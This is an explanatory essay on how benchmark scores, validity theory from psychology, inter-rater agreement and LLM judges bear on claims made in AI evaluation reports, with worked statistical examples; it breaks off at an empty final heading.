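# Matching claims in AI evaluation reports to what the benchmark measures

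## Scores, constructs and claims

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies run the same benchmark on many models. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) add in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the people who use a benchmark take its tasks to represent some capability or kind of work, which is why people care about the score. The European Union's AI Act also lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. But a benchmark score measures performance on particular tasks, while buyers, regulators and journalists mostly want to know about something broader, such as whether a system reasons well or tells the truth. Psychologists faced the same problem with intelligence and personality tests,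 and most of the vocabulary for dealing with it comes from them.

Suppose an AI system attempts 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students, and solves 15. One writer reports a score of 75%, another writes that the system is competent at olympiad problems, and a third writes that it has human-level mathematical reasoning. All three rely on the same 20 marked answers. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish steps that reports on AI tend to treat as one.

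Salaudeen and colleagues call the set of 20 problems the measurement instrument, meaning any tool for gathering observations or assigning values (a survey or a user study would also count). Measurement is assigning the value, here 75% accuracy. Evaluation is interpreting that value in context, for instance as a sign of skill at competition mathematics. A claim is whatever someone then asserts or decides about the system. Their sample evaluation is proficiency in "competition-level algebra", but olympiad papers also include geometry, number theory and combinatorics, so even this modest evaluation depends on which 20 problems were in the set.

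Claims also differ in whether they are about a criterion or a construct. A criterion, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook, is directly observable. A construct, such as mathematical reasoning, trustworthiness or honesty, can only be inferred from indicators. Salaudeen and colleagues compare two claims that someone might base on a good olympiad score. They think it is fairly reasonable to claim that the system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, because olympiad problems use related techniques. Claiming that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert requires a much larger inference, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and olympiad problems give little evidence of these.

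Solving olympiad problems is weak evidence that a system can answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, because olympiad problems are meant to be solvable with secondary-school mathematics and linear algebra is mostly a university subject. This hardly matters, since anyone who doubts the claim can give the system the textbook questions and count the correct answers. No such check exists for "mathematical reasoning", which is the practical difference between a construct and a criterion such as textbook performance. A given system may well be capable of mathematical reasoning, but fifteen solved problems would still be thin evidence for it.

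How much evidence a claim needs depends on how far it goes beyond what was measured. Salaudeen and colleagues work this through for GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If the claim is that a system answers such questions accurately, it concerns the same thing GPQA measures, but someone must still show that the questions cover the subjects and that the result holds outside the test. If the claim is about scientific question-answering in general, someone must also show that GPQA scores predict it. A claim about general reasoning needs still more evidence. In the paper that introduced GPQA, the only source of evidence they considered, they found no comparison with other tests of reasoning and no clear way to tell reasoning from memorized knowledge. A claim about medical diagnosis would need evidence for each step from GPQA to scientific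 reasoning, then to medical reasoning, and then to correct diagnoses. They also insist that a score too weak to support a broad claim can still support a narrow one. This seems right, since an overstated result can usually be fixed by narrowing the claim and only sometimes needs a new test.

### Kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. Psychologists divide it into kinds, each used to answer a different question.

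Content validity is the degree to which test items represent everything the claim is about. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the usual way to establish it, which is to define the universe of relevant items and sample from it systematically. For example, 20 algebra problems would be a poor sample of olympiad mathematics, and any 20 olympiad problems, whatever their topics, would be a poor sample of reasoning.

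Criterion validity is the extent to which test scores correlate with an independent standard that the tester cares about. Psychologists call it predictive when the standard is measured later than the test, and concurrent when both are measured at about the same time. The tester need not care about the test itself. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but finds that scores on a block test predict something useful. Similarly, if olympiad scores correlated with scores on the algebra textbook across many AI systems, an evaluator could use the olympiad to predict textbook scores without settling what either test measures.

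Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is supposed to measure, and little else. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways it can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, something outside the construct affects the scores. For example, a history test with difficult prose will give poor readers scores that are too low for their knowledge of history, while a reading test that uses a well-known passage will give scores that are too high to people who already know it. An AI system that saw the olympiad problems and their solutions during training will likewise get a score that is too high.

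Two kinds of evidence bear on construct validity. Convergent validity is the extent to which a score agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity is the extent to which it differs from measures of constructs that are supposed to be different. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) shows why both are necessary, using 1936 data on a test of social intelligence. Three parts of the test (memory for names and faces, sense of humor, and recognition of mental states) correlated with one another at .30, .23 and .31, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Those figures alone might be modest support for the test, but the same three parts correlated at .31, .48 and .47 with parts of a general mental alertness test that used similar kinds of task. Because the parts correlated at least as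 strongly with a test of something else as with one another, the data gave no reason to think that the social intelligence test measured a separate ability.

Such correlations can sometimes put rough limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores comes from the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, where creativity is defined to exclude knowledge. If the test correlates at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in its scores (.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates at .60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for the creative part is 36% (.60 squared). The true share then lies between 36% and 84%. This range is wide, but it is more informative than simply calling the test "valid".

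External validity is the extent to which a result holds in other settings, such as with differently worded questions, free answers in place of multiple choice, or other users. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the score. A hospital that buys a system because of its examination results may find that those results were a poor guide to how the system works on the ward, and a laboratory that trains its models toward one benchmark may neglect abilities that the benchmark leaves out. Salaudeen and colleagues list consequential validity as a separate kind of validity, whereas Messick counted consequences as part of the evidence on what a score means. He also distinguished harm that follows from a flawed measurement, which is a problem for the people who build tests, from harm that follows from an accurate one, which is a problem of social policy.

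### What validity belongs to

Cronbach and Meehl thought it naive to ask whether a test is valid, since a single test can support some inferences and fail to support others. "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," they wrote. They imagine a test, X, that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no further defense. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations are possible. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail.

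More evidence can then distinguish between the readings. Suppose X also correlates at .45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition now looks unlikely, and anxiety looks more likely if the best current theory of anxiety predicts this whole pattern. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for a set of predicted relations like this, which link constructs to each other and to observations. They held that nobody can validate a claim about a construct without one. AI evaluation mostly lacks such networks, as Salaudeen and colleagues concede. There is no agreed account of how "reasoning" in a language model should relate to memory, to knowledge or to any particular test score.

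Messick kept the view that validity belongs to the meaning of scores and widened it to cover the actions people base on them. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this view into a procedure. Whoever proposes an interpretation should write out the argument from the test responses to the conclusion, stating every inference and assumption. Validation consists of checking whether the argument is complete and its steps are plausible. For the olympiad, the argument would have to assume that the marking was correct, that the system had not seen the solutions, that the 20 problems fairly represent the olympiad, and, least plausibly, that olympiad problems call on most of what people mean by mathematical reasoning.

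Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected this approach for a shorter one. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. On this account, validity is a fact about the instrument, regardless of what anyone has shown about it, and a correlation with other measures does not establish it. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, points out that intelligence tests predict college grades, but nobody thinks they measure college grades. It argues that since most things correlate a little with most other things, defining measurement as correlation would make every test a valid measure of nearly everything.

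A later paper, *The End of Construct Validity*, continues the criticism with an example from chemistry. Early chemists interpreted certain measurements as amounts of phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that they believed burning things gave off. If validity depends on how well the available evidence supports an interpretation, the paper argues, then those interpretations were valid at the time and became invalid when the theory fell, which it calls absurd. A defender of Cronbach and Meehl could answer that the interpretation was well supported but false, and that people who must decide now can rely only on the available evidence. *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (Cizek, 2015) makes a different objection, aimed more at Messick, that the one word "validity" has to cover both what a score means and whether a given use of it is justified, although these call for different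 evidence.

For someone reading an AI report, the dispute matters less than it might seem. The view that validity belongs to interpretations is more practical, because a reader can fault a particular sentence without rejecting the rest of the work. But Borsboom and colleagues ask whether something in the system matches the method's name and causes the scores to vary, a question that is easy to skip when the name is impressive.

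### Agreement, labels and detector scores

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or another rater makes it. A system that solves 15, 14 and 15 of the 20 problems on three attempts has a fairly reliable score, while one that solves 15, 8 and 18 does not. The score also depends partly on chance in which problems were chosen. If the 20 were a random sample from a large pool, a score of 15 would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 89% for the system's accuracy on the whole pool.

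Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible, and the evidence for validity is agreement between methods as different as possible. In one of their data sets, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy with a reliability of .82, but the ratings correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The test's own low reliability (.28) explains part of that weak correlation. But the courtesy ratings also correlated at .74 with the children's ratings of honesty, so the children may have been reporting how much they liked each other in general more than either trait.

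Scoring a test requires a reference label for each item, which is the answer or category that the scorer treats as true. Computer scientists also call it a "gold label" or "ground truth", but it can be wrong. If the answer key is wrong on one of the 20 problems, a system that solves them all correctly will score 19. The problem is more serious when the test is meant to measure a construct. Cronbach and Meehl describe a researcher who checks a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against the ratings of a psychiatrist, who rates an easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. They observe that the psychiatrist's ratings may then be no better than the test they are used to check.

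Much of the evidence on AI systems concerns hallucination, defined here as model output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. Some researchers count any factual error, while others count only statements that a supplied document does not support, so a hallucination rate means little without the definition used. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about aggressiveness. If one psychologist takes the term to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not.

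Where people supply the labels, researchers usually check whether two raters agree. Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other, because raters who mostly choose the common label will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters read 100 answers. Both call 10 of them hallucinated and 80 sound. They disagree on the other 10, and each rater calls 5 of those hallucinated. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each rater uses "hallucinated" 15% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, and kappa is 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61. If both raters had used the two labels equally often, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. A kappa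 of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, but two raters who share the same mistaken idea of a hallucination can also reach 1.

A detector scores each output by how likely it is to have some property, such as being hallucinated. Usually one picks a threshold and flags every output that scores above it. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that have the property, and recall is the share of outputs with the property that the detector flags. Both depend on reference labels to determine which outputs have the property. For example, if 20 of 100 answers are hallucinated and a detector flags 25 answers, 15 of them hallucinated, its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Its overall accuracy is 85%, only five percentage points higher than that of a detector that never flags anything.

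Precision also depends on how common the property is. This detector wrongly flags 10 of the 80 sound answers, or one in eight. At that rate, if it were given 820 answers, of which the same 20 are hallucinated, it would wrongly flag about 100 of the 800 sound ones. Recall would stay at 75%, but precision would drop to 15/115, about 13%. Precision on a test set in which half the answers are hallucinated is therefore a poor estimate of precision in a product whose answers are mostly sound.

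AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen item with the property a higher score than a randomly chosen item without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one hallucinated and one sound answer. The detector ranks all of them correctly except the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

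AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change just because hallucinations become rarer. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors. But because it depends only on order, it does not measure what users will experience. Halving all five scores leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but a product that flags every answer scoring above 0.5 would go from flagging two answers to flagging none.

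## A review of 445 language-model benchmarks

The people who build a benchmark are usually best placed to show what its scores mean. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark builders do this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated 2018 to 2024. They kept the 2,189 papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" (large language model) or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed papers that did not introduce a benchmark or that required audio or video, which left 522. After reading these, 29 experts kept 445.

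For each paper, the experts filled in a questionnaire that covers four connected parts: the phenomenon to be measured, a task that represents it, a metric that scores the answers, and a claim about the result. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. The claim is whatever someone concludes about a model's reasoning. A weakness in any of these parts weakens the claim. For example, exact match gives full marks for a correct number reached by faulty reasoning.

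According to Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the papers define the phenomenon they aim to measure. Without a definition, readers cannot tell what would count against a claim about "reasoning" or "safety". The experts judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. Contested definitions were common among benchmarks of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) that measure things like "harmlessness". The appendix instead counts slightly more contested definitions (225) than widely agreed ones (203), so "about half" is the safest reading. A claim that uses a contested word should come with its definition.

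Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that someone might actually need. The review found that 40.7% rely at least partly on constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Constructed tasks can be good tests of an ability, but a claim that the model will be useful at work then needs separate evidence, which few papers provide. The review reports that 31.2% compare their results with a more realistic setting, but this figure seems to include 119 benchmarks that the experts already considered realistic. Only 23 papers made the comparison.

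Only 16.0% of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader cannot tell whether a model that scores two points higher is better or the difference is due to chance.

Finally, 53.4% offer evidence of construct validity. This criterion was easy to meet because the questionnaire required only that the authors directly address their benchmark's validity, and an argument that the design captures users' intentions could count. The figure therefore does not show how many of the benchmarks are valid.

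The experts judged the claims to be within the scope of the paper's own definition in 435 cases and outside it in 18. But they compared the claims only with the definition, not with the task. Authors who define reasoning broadly, test it with word problems and then claim a result about reasoning would be judged within scope.

### Repairing GSM8K

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and illustrate them with GSM8K. Suppose a team wants to rebuild GSM8K so that its scores can support a claim about mathematical reasoning.

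The first recommendation is to define the phenomenon. GSM8K's creators called their problems "useful for probing the informal reasoning ability of large language models", and said the difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. They could label each problem with how much of each skill it requires and report the two separately. The second recommendation is to measure the phenomenon and little else. GSM8K also requires arithmetic, so its creators gave their own model a calculator, but a laboratory that omits the calculator may get a lower score from the same model. The review suggests that models answer with an expression, such as 3 × (12 − 4), and that the scoring program calculate the result.

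The problems should also represent the whole range of the task. GSM8K's creators gave their writers varied starting prompts and had people check the results. The team could add reworded versions of each problem, because small changes in wording can affect a model's answer. The fourth recommendation, to acknowledge the limits of reused data, would apply only to the rebuilt version, because the original was written from scratch. The team should therefore test models on both versions and explain any difference in scores.

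The fifth is to prepare for contamination, which happens when test problems or close relatives of them end up in a model's training data. Contamination has probably inflated GSM8K scores, since models did markedly worse on new problems of the same kind that other researchers wrote. The team could keep some problems secret and add a "canary string" to the public file, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the file and exclude it from training data. The original did fairly well on the sixth, statistical comparison, because it included repeated runs and standard deviations.

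The benchmark had no error analysis, which is the seventh recommendation. The team could sort wrong answers into misread problems, faulty steps and formatting mistakes. If most were misread problems, the benchmark would be largely a reading test. The last recommendation is to justify construct validity, which here means explaining how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general.

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but that problems arise when people treat the result as evidence of logical reasoning. Most of the repairs would make the benchmark a better test of word problems. Only the last addresses the broader claim about reasoning, and even a good explanation would need support from other reasoning tests.

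### The review by its own standard

The review is also a measurement, with a questionnaire as its task and percentages as its metric. To check its reliability, two experts independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. Their mean kappa over 30 questions was 0.524, which the review calls moderate. It uses the Brennan–Prediger version of kappa, which assumes that guessing raters would choose every answer equally often. The average conceals large differences between questions:

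| Question | Main result | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the claims fit the definition? | 435 yes, 18 no | 92.7% | 0.854 |
| Do other researchers contest the definition? | 47.8% | 48.8% | 0.317 |
| Do the authors address validity? | 53.4% | 53.7% | 0.305 |
| How closely does the task resemble real use? | under 10% fully | 31.7% | 0.146 |
| How did the authors choose the items? | 17.1% partly or wholly at random | 37.8% | 0.122 |
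| Does the paper define its phenomenon? | 78.2% | 53.7% | 0.073 |

The last row is the most worrying because two experts answering a yes-or-no question agreed only slightly more than half the time. If each had answered yes 78.2% of the time, they would have agreed 66% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be negative. The agreement in the first row is also weaker than it looks. Nearly every answer there is yes, so two raters would agree about 92% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be close to zero. Disagreements can cancel out in a total, so the percentages may still be roughly right, but their decimal places mean little. The review gives no agreement figure for the question behind the 16.0%, although it should be easier to tell whether a paper reports error bars than whether its definition is adequate.

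The choice of papers also limits the review's conclusions. The corpus ends in 2024, and the keyword search missed papers that say "dataset" or "test suite" but never "benchmark". Bean and colleagues acknowledge that relying on conference papers excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review. When they tested the GPT-4o mini screening on 50 papers, it missed one of the nine that a human would have kept. With only nine such papers, the true miss rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly half. The review is good evidence that weak validation was common in conference papers up to 2024, but it doesn't establish how common it is in AI evaluation as a whole.

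### What benchmark scores have in common

Only 35.2% of the papers compare their results with those of similar benchmarks. Other researchers can do this afterwards with public score tables, using methods from intelligence testing. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by one of the review's authors, starts from the latent factor model:

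x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one AI model's benchmark scores, and f is a shorter list of capabilities that can't be observed directly. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each capability, and e is everything else, including the quirks of particular benchmarks. If two benchmarks depend on a single capability with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, and all variables are on a standard scale, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The researcher starts with the observed correlations and looks for the loadings that best reproduce them. Separate groups of loadings for mathematics and history tests would be some evidence of separate capabilities.

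Kearns applied this to 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models that closed in March 2025. The scores came from 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks ranging from logical deduction to spotting sarcasm. The ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, with 72% of the variance that the factors explained. Models with more parameters (the values set in training) tended to score higher on this factor, and parameter count statistically accounted for 47% of the factor's variation. Kearns concluded that the supposed general ability was a stand-in for size. That goes too far, because size leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and a measure of general capability should rise with size if larger models are more capable in general.

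Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which each capability depends partly on size:

f = w log n + ε

Here n is the number of parameters, w is how much each capability grows with size, and ε is the part that size does not explain. The model also uses an S-shaped curve to link capabilities to scores, because accuracy levels off near chance at one end and near 100% at the other. This model produced three factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance, instead of one dominant factor. Kearns attributes the change to including size, but the S-shaped version without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have made the difference. The number of capabilities found therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of curve.

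Kearns also tested whether these capabilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the advantage came from one of the 19 tasks. The thesis presents better prediction as one of its main results, but the evidence for it is weak.

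The dominant factor also appears in newer models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks and found a first factor that accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance and closely tracked release date. The four benchmarks that imitate paid work or the use of software tools did not form a separate factor. Yet several factors predicted scores on these four slightly better than one general index did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. Zhu recommends that anyone who claims validity for a benchmark say which of these two tests it passed, the one for a separate factor or the one for better prediction.

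*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also found that a benchmark's name can be a poor guide to what it measures. Across 53 models and 56 benchmarks, rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. In one group of benchmarks, using a language model as the grader predicted similar rankings better than testing the same concept did. The study also examined BBQ, a test of social bias. In one BBQ question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" out of bias or because it reasons poorly, and accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks.

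These correlations show that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is, by itself, little evidence of reasoning as distinct from general ability. They do not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model. Newer and larger models may improve at two separate abilities at once, and Desai and colleagues did not remove this trend. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children of different ages for a similar reason, because both increase as children grow.

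Answers to individual questions can reveal problems that don't show in the total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) includes a factor analysis of a test of basic deduction, in which models work out what various animals fear. The questions grouped by answer, with all 240 "sheep" questions in one group and 326 of the 332 "wolf" questions in another. A model's score may therefore depend partly on which animals it tends to name.

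### These questions or questions like them

A narrower gap exists even when nobody disputes what a benchmark measures. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions of the same kind that could have been in it. The best estimate of both is often the same percentage, but the uncertainty differs.

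Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a model attempts each one five times. It always gets 70 right, always gets 10 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 20. Its accuracy is 80%. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from the 20 questions on which its answers vary. For generalized accuracy, there is also the luck of which 100 questions the authors chose. With m questions and k attempts at each, the standard errors are:

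benchmark accuracy: √(w / mk)

generalized accuracy: √(b / m + w / mk)

In these formulas, w is the average variance between attempts at the same question, and b is the variance of the model's chance of success across questions. In the example, w is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. The average squared chance of success is 0.70 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.75, so b is 0.75 − 0.80² = 0.11. The first standard error is 1.0 percentage point and the second is about 3.5. The 95% interval is about 78% to 82% for these questions, but 73% to 87% for questions like them.

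Even unlimited attempts would only narrow the second interval to about 73.5% to 86.5%, because 92% of the variance comes from the choice of questions. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a real benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks with three attempts at each, differences between tasks similarly made up 85% to 92% of the variance.

The right interval depends on the claim. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends the narrower target for reporting a score on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and the wider one when the problems represent a population of tasks. The choice can change the conclusion. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

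Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and recommend the generalized linear mixed model, which can narrow the wider interval. It estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and uses both to predict the chance of a correct answer. This method requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. In the difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, chemistry questions were especially hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how the models did.

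A large number of questions can also make a score look more precise than it is if many of them are variations on the same few. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses 100 templates for mathematics problems, with 20 versions of each. Despite the 2,000 problems, a model's score in one language has a standard error of 2.29 points, and halving it would take about 400 templates. Yet 10 templates were enough to rank the models in nearly the same order as all 100. A benchmark can therefore rank models well while giving only a rough estimate of each model's accuracy.

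These wider intervals assume that the questions are something like a random sample. Yet Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling even in part, while 12.3% relied entirely on material that was easy to obtain. If a benchmark leaves out a kind of problem, no interval calculated from the remaining problems will allow for it. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that SWE-bench, a popular test of programming ability, takes all its tasks from 12 Python repositories (collections of code). More tasks from the same 12 would make the score more precise but would reveal little about how a model handles other code.

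## AI judges and what agreement between raters shows

All these calculations assume that each answer was graded accurately. A program can grade an answer that is a number, but language models mostly write free text, and a reader has to decide whether a text is accurate or harmless. Often that reader is now an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. It receives the text, instructions on what to look for and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a score, a label or a preference between two texts. Many published hallucination rates come from such judges, as do many of the reference labels that researchers use to test hallucination detectors.

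Researchers usually validate a judge by asking people to label a sample of the same texts. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge decides whether a model's response violates a rubric. Six people checked 90 responses, two people per response. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (a kappa of 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (0.76). *EUDAIMONIA* concludes that the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another, which is the usual standard.

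*Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of magistrate-level legal work, compared four AI judges with each other and found that they ranked the tested models almost identically (0.984 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper takes this as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality. That may well be right, but the judges would also have agreed if all four preferred longer answers.

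### Two raters who agree and are wrong

Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are hallucinated. Two raters, who could be people or LLM judges, each flag 200 answers as hallucinated, mostly long ones. Both flag 180 of the same answers and neither flags 780, so they agree on 960. Observed agreement is 96%, chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%, and kappa is 0.28 / 0.32 = 0.875, which most researchers would call excellent.

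Now suppose someone checks every answer against reliable sources and finds that only 60 of the first rater's flags are right. Precision and recall are both 60/200, or 30%. The rater's labels match the correct ones on 720 answers (60 correct flags and 660 sound answers left unflagged), which gives a kappa of 0.04 / 0.32 = 0.125. Flagging 200 answers at random would have caught about 40 hallucinations, so the rater is only slightly better than chance. The second rater shares 180 of the first rater's flags and so has between 40 and 80 correct flags, for a precision of at most 40%.

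Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error, explains how this can happen. It treats each score as a stable part plus random noise, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from the stable part. Noise weakens correlations, so the correlation between a score X and a measured target Y is:

r(X, Y) = r(stable part of X, stable part of Y) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

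The first term on the right cannot be greater than 1. Hence:

r(X, Y) ≤ √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

When two raters flag the same number of items, kappa equals the ordinary correlation between their labels. If the two raters in the example are interchangeable, their reliability is therefore 0.875. The target is known without error, so its reliability is 1, and the correlation between a rater's labels and the target can be at most √0.875, or about 0.94. The actual correlation is 0.125.

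The bound sets only an upper limit on a rater's correlation with the target. When reliability is high, that correlation could be high or zero, depending on the first term, the correlation between the stable part and the target. Nobody can measure that term by comparing the raters with each other. Here the stable part is mostly a preference for flagging long answers. The bound is more informative when agreement is low. If two interchangeable raters correlate at only 0.25, neither can correlate with the target at more than 0.5.

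### Comparisons between judges and people

Researchers can also check a judge's consistency by having it score the same text several times. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models that run on local computers, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A very small GPT-2 model wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Each judge scored every answer three times from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet the correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. On average, LLaMA's scores were also about 23 points higher than the human scores, and Qwen's were about 10 points higher.

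The two judges correlated more closely with each other (0.531) than either did with people. Answer length did not explain the gap, since removing its effect only changed the correlations to 0.265 and 0.364. Nor did noise in the human scores, since pairs of the nine people correlated at 0.967 on average. Both judges are much weaker than current frontier models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about how those models would perform. But self-consistency is weak evidence of accuracy for any judge, since a program that gives every answer 70 points is perfectly consistent.

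A correlation can also be strong overall but weak within a single class of items. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) studies judges that check whether records in two databases refer to the same thing. For example, one database may list the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* and the other the whole film series. An alignment system labels each pair a match or a non-match, and the judge scores that decision from 0 to 10. For comparison, Ravideshik and Kejriwal scored 102 pairs themselves without seeing each other's scores, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.902.

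The three judges' scores had overall rank correlations of 0.860 to 0.920 with the human scores. When the judges could see the system's decision, the correlation was 0.779 to 0.867 on non-matching pairs but only 0.228 to 0.412 on matching pairs. The judges may have been rationalizing the decision they saw, but Ravideshik and Kejriwal caution that the low correlation does not establish this. The human scores for matching pairs were all high, and a narrow range of scores lowers the correlation even for a good judge. There were also only 50 matching pairs. The split does show that much of the overall correlation came from telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, which is easier than grading pairs within either class.

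Averaging can also raise agreement between raters. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges and people rated 300 responses for traits such as deference and guardedness. Their ratings of individual responses correlated at 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait, and agreement was substantially better when the ratings were averaged by model. A judge may therefore be useful for ranking models but unreliable for deciding whether a particular response is deferential.

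Agreement rates also don't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. Of all answers, it rejected 10.8% that the raters accepted and accepted 0.9% that they rejected, so it scored the tested model's accuracy at 62.1%, while the raters scored it at 72.0%. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), by contrast, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on the same 50 responses.

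Even a small bias in an AI judge can mislead people who compare two systems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined how often statistical tests on judge scores find a difference between systems that doesn't exist. For ratings on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, most agreement measures gave no protection against these false positives. The false-positive rate was still high at an agreement of 0.90 and became normal only above 0.99. A judge that is very precise but slightly favors one system will produce a small, steady difference in scores, which a statistical test will detect even if the systems are equally good.

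### When the human labels are the problem

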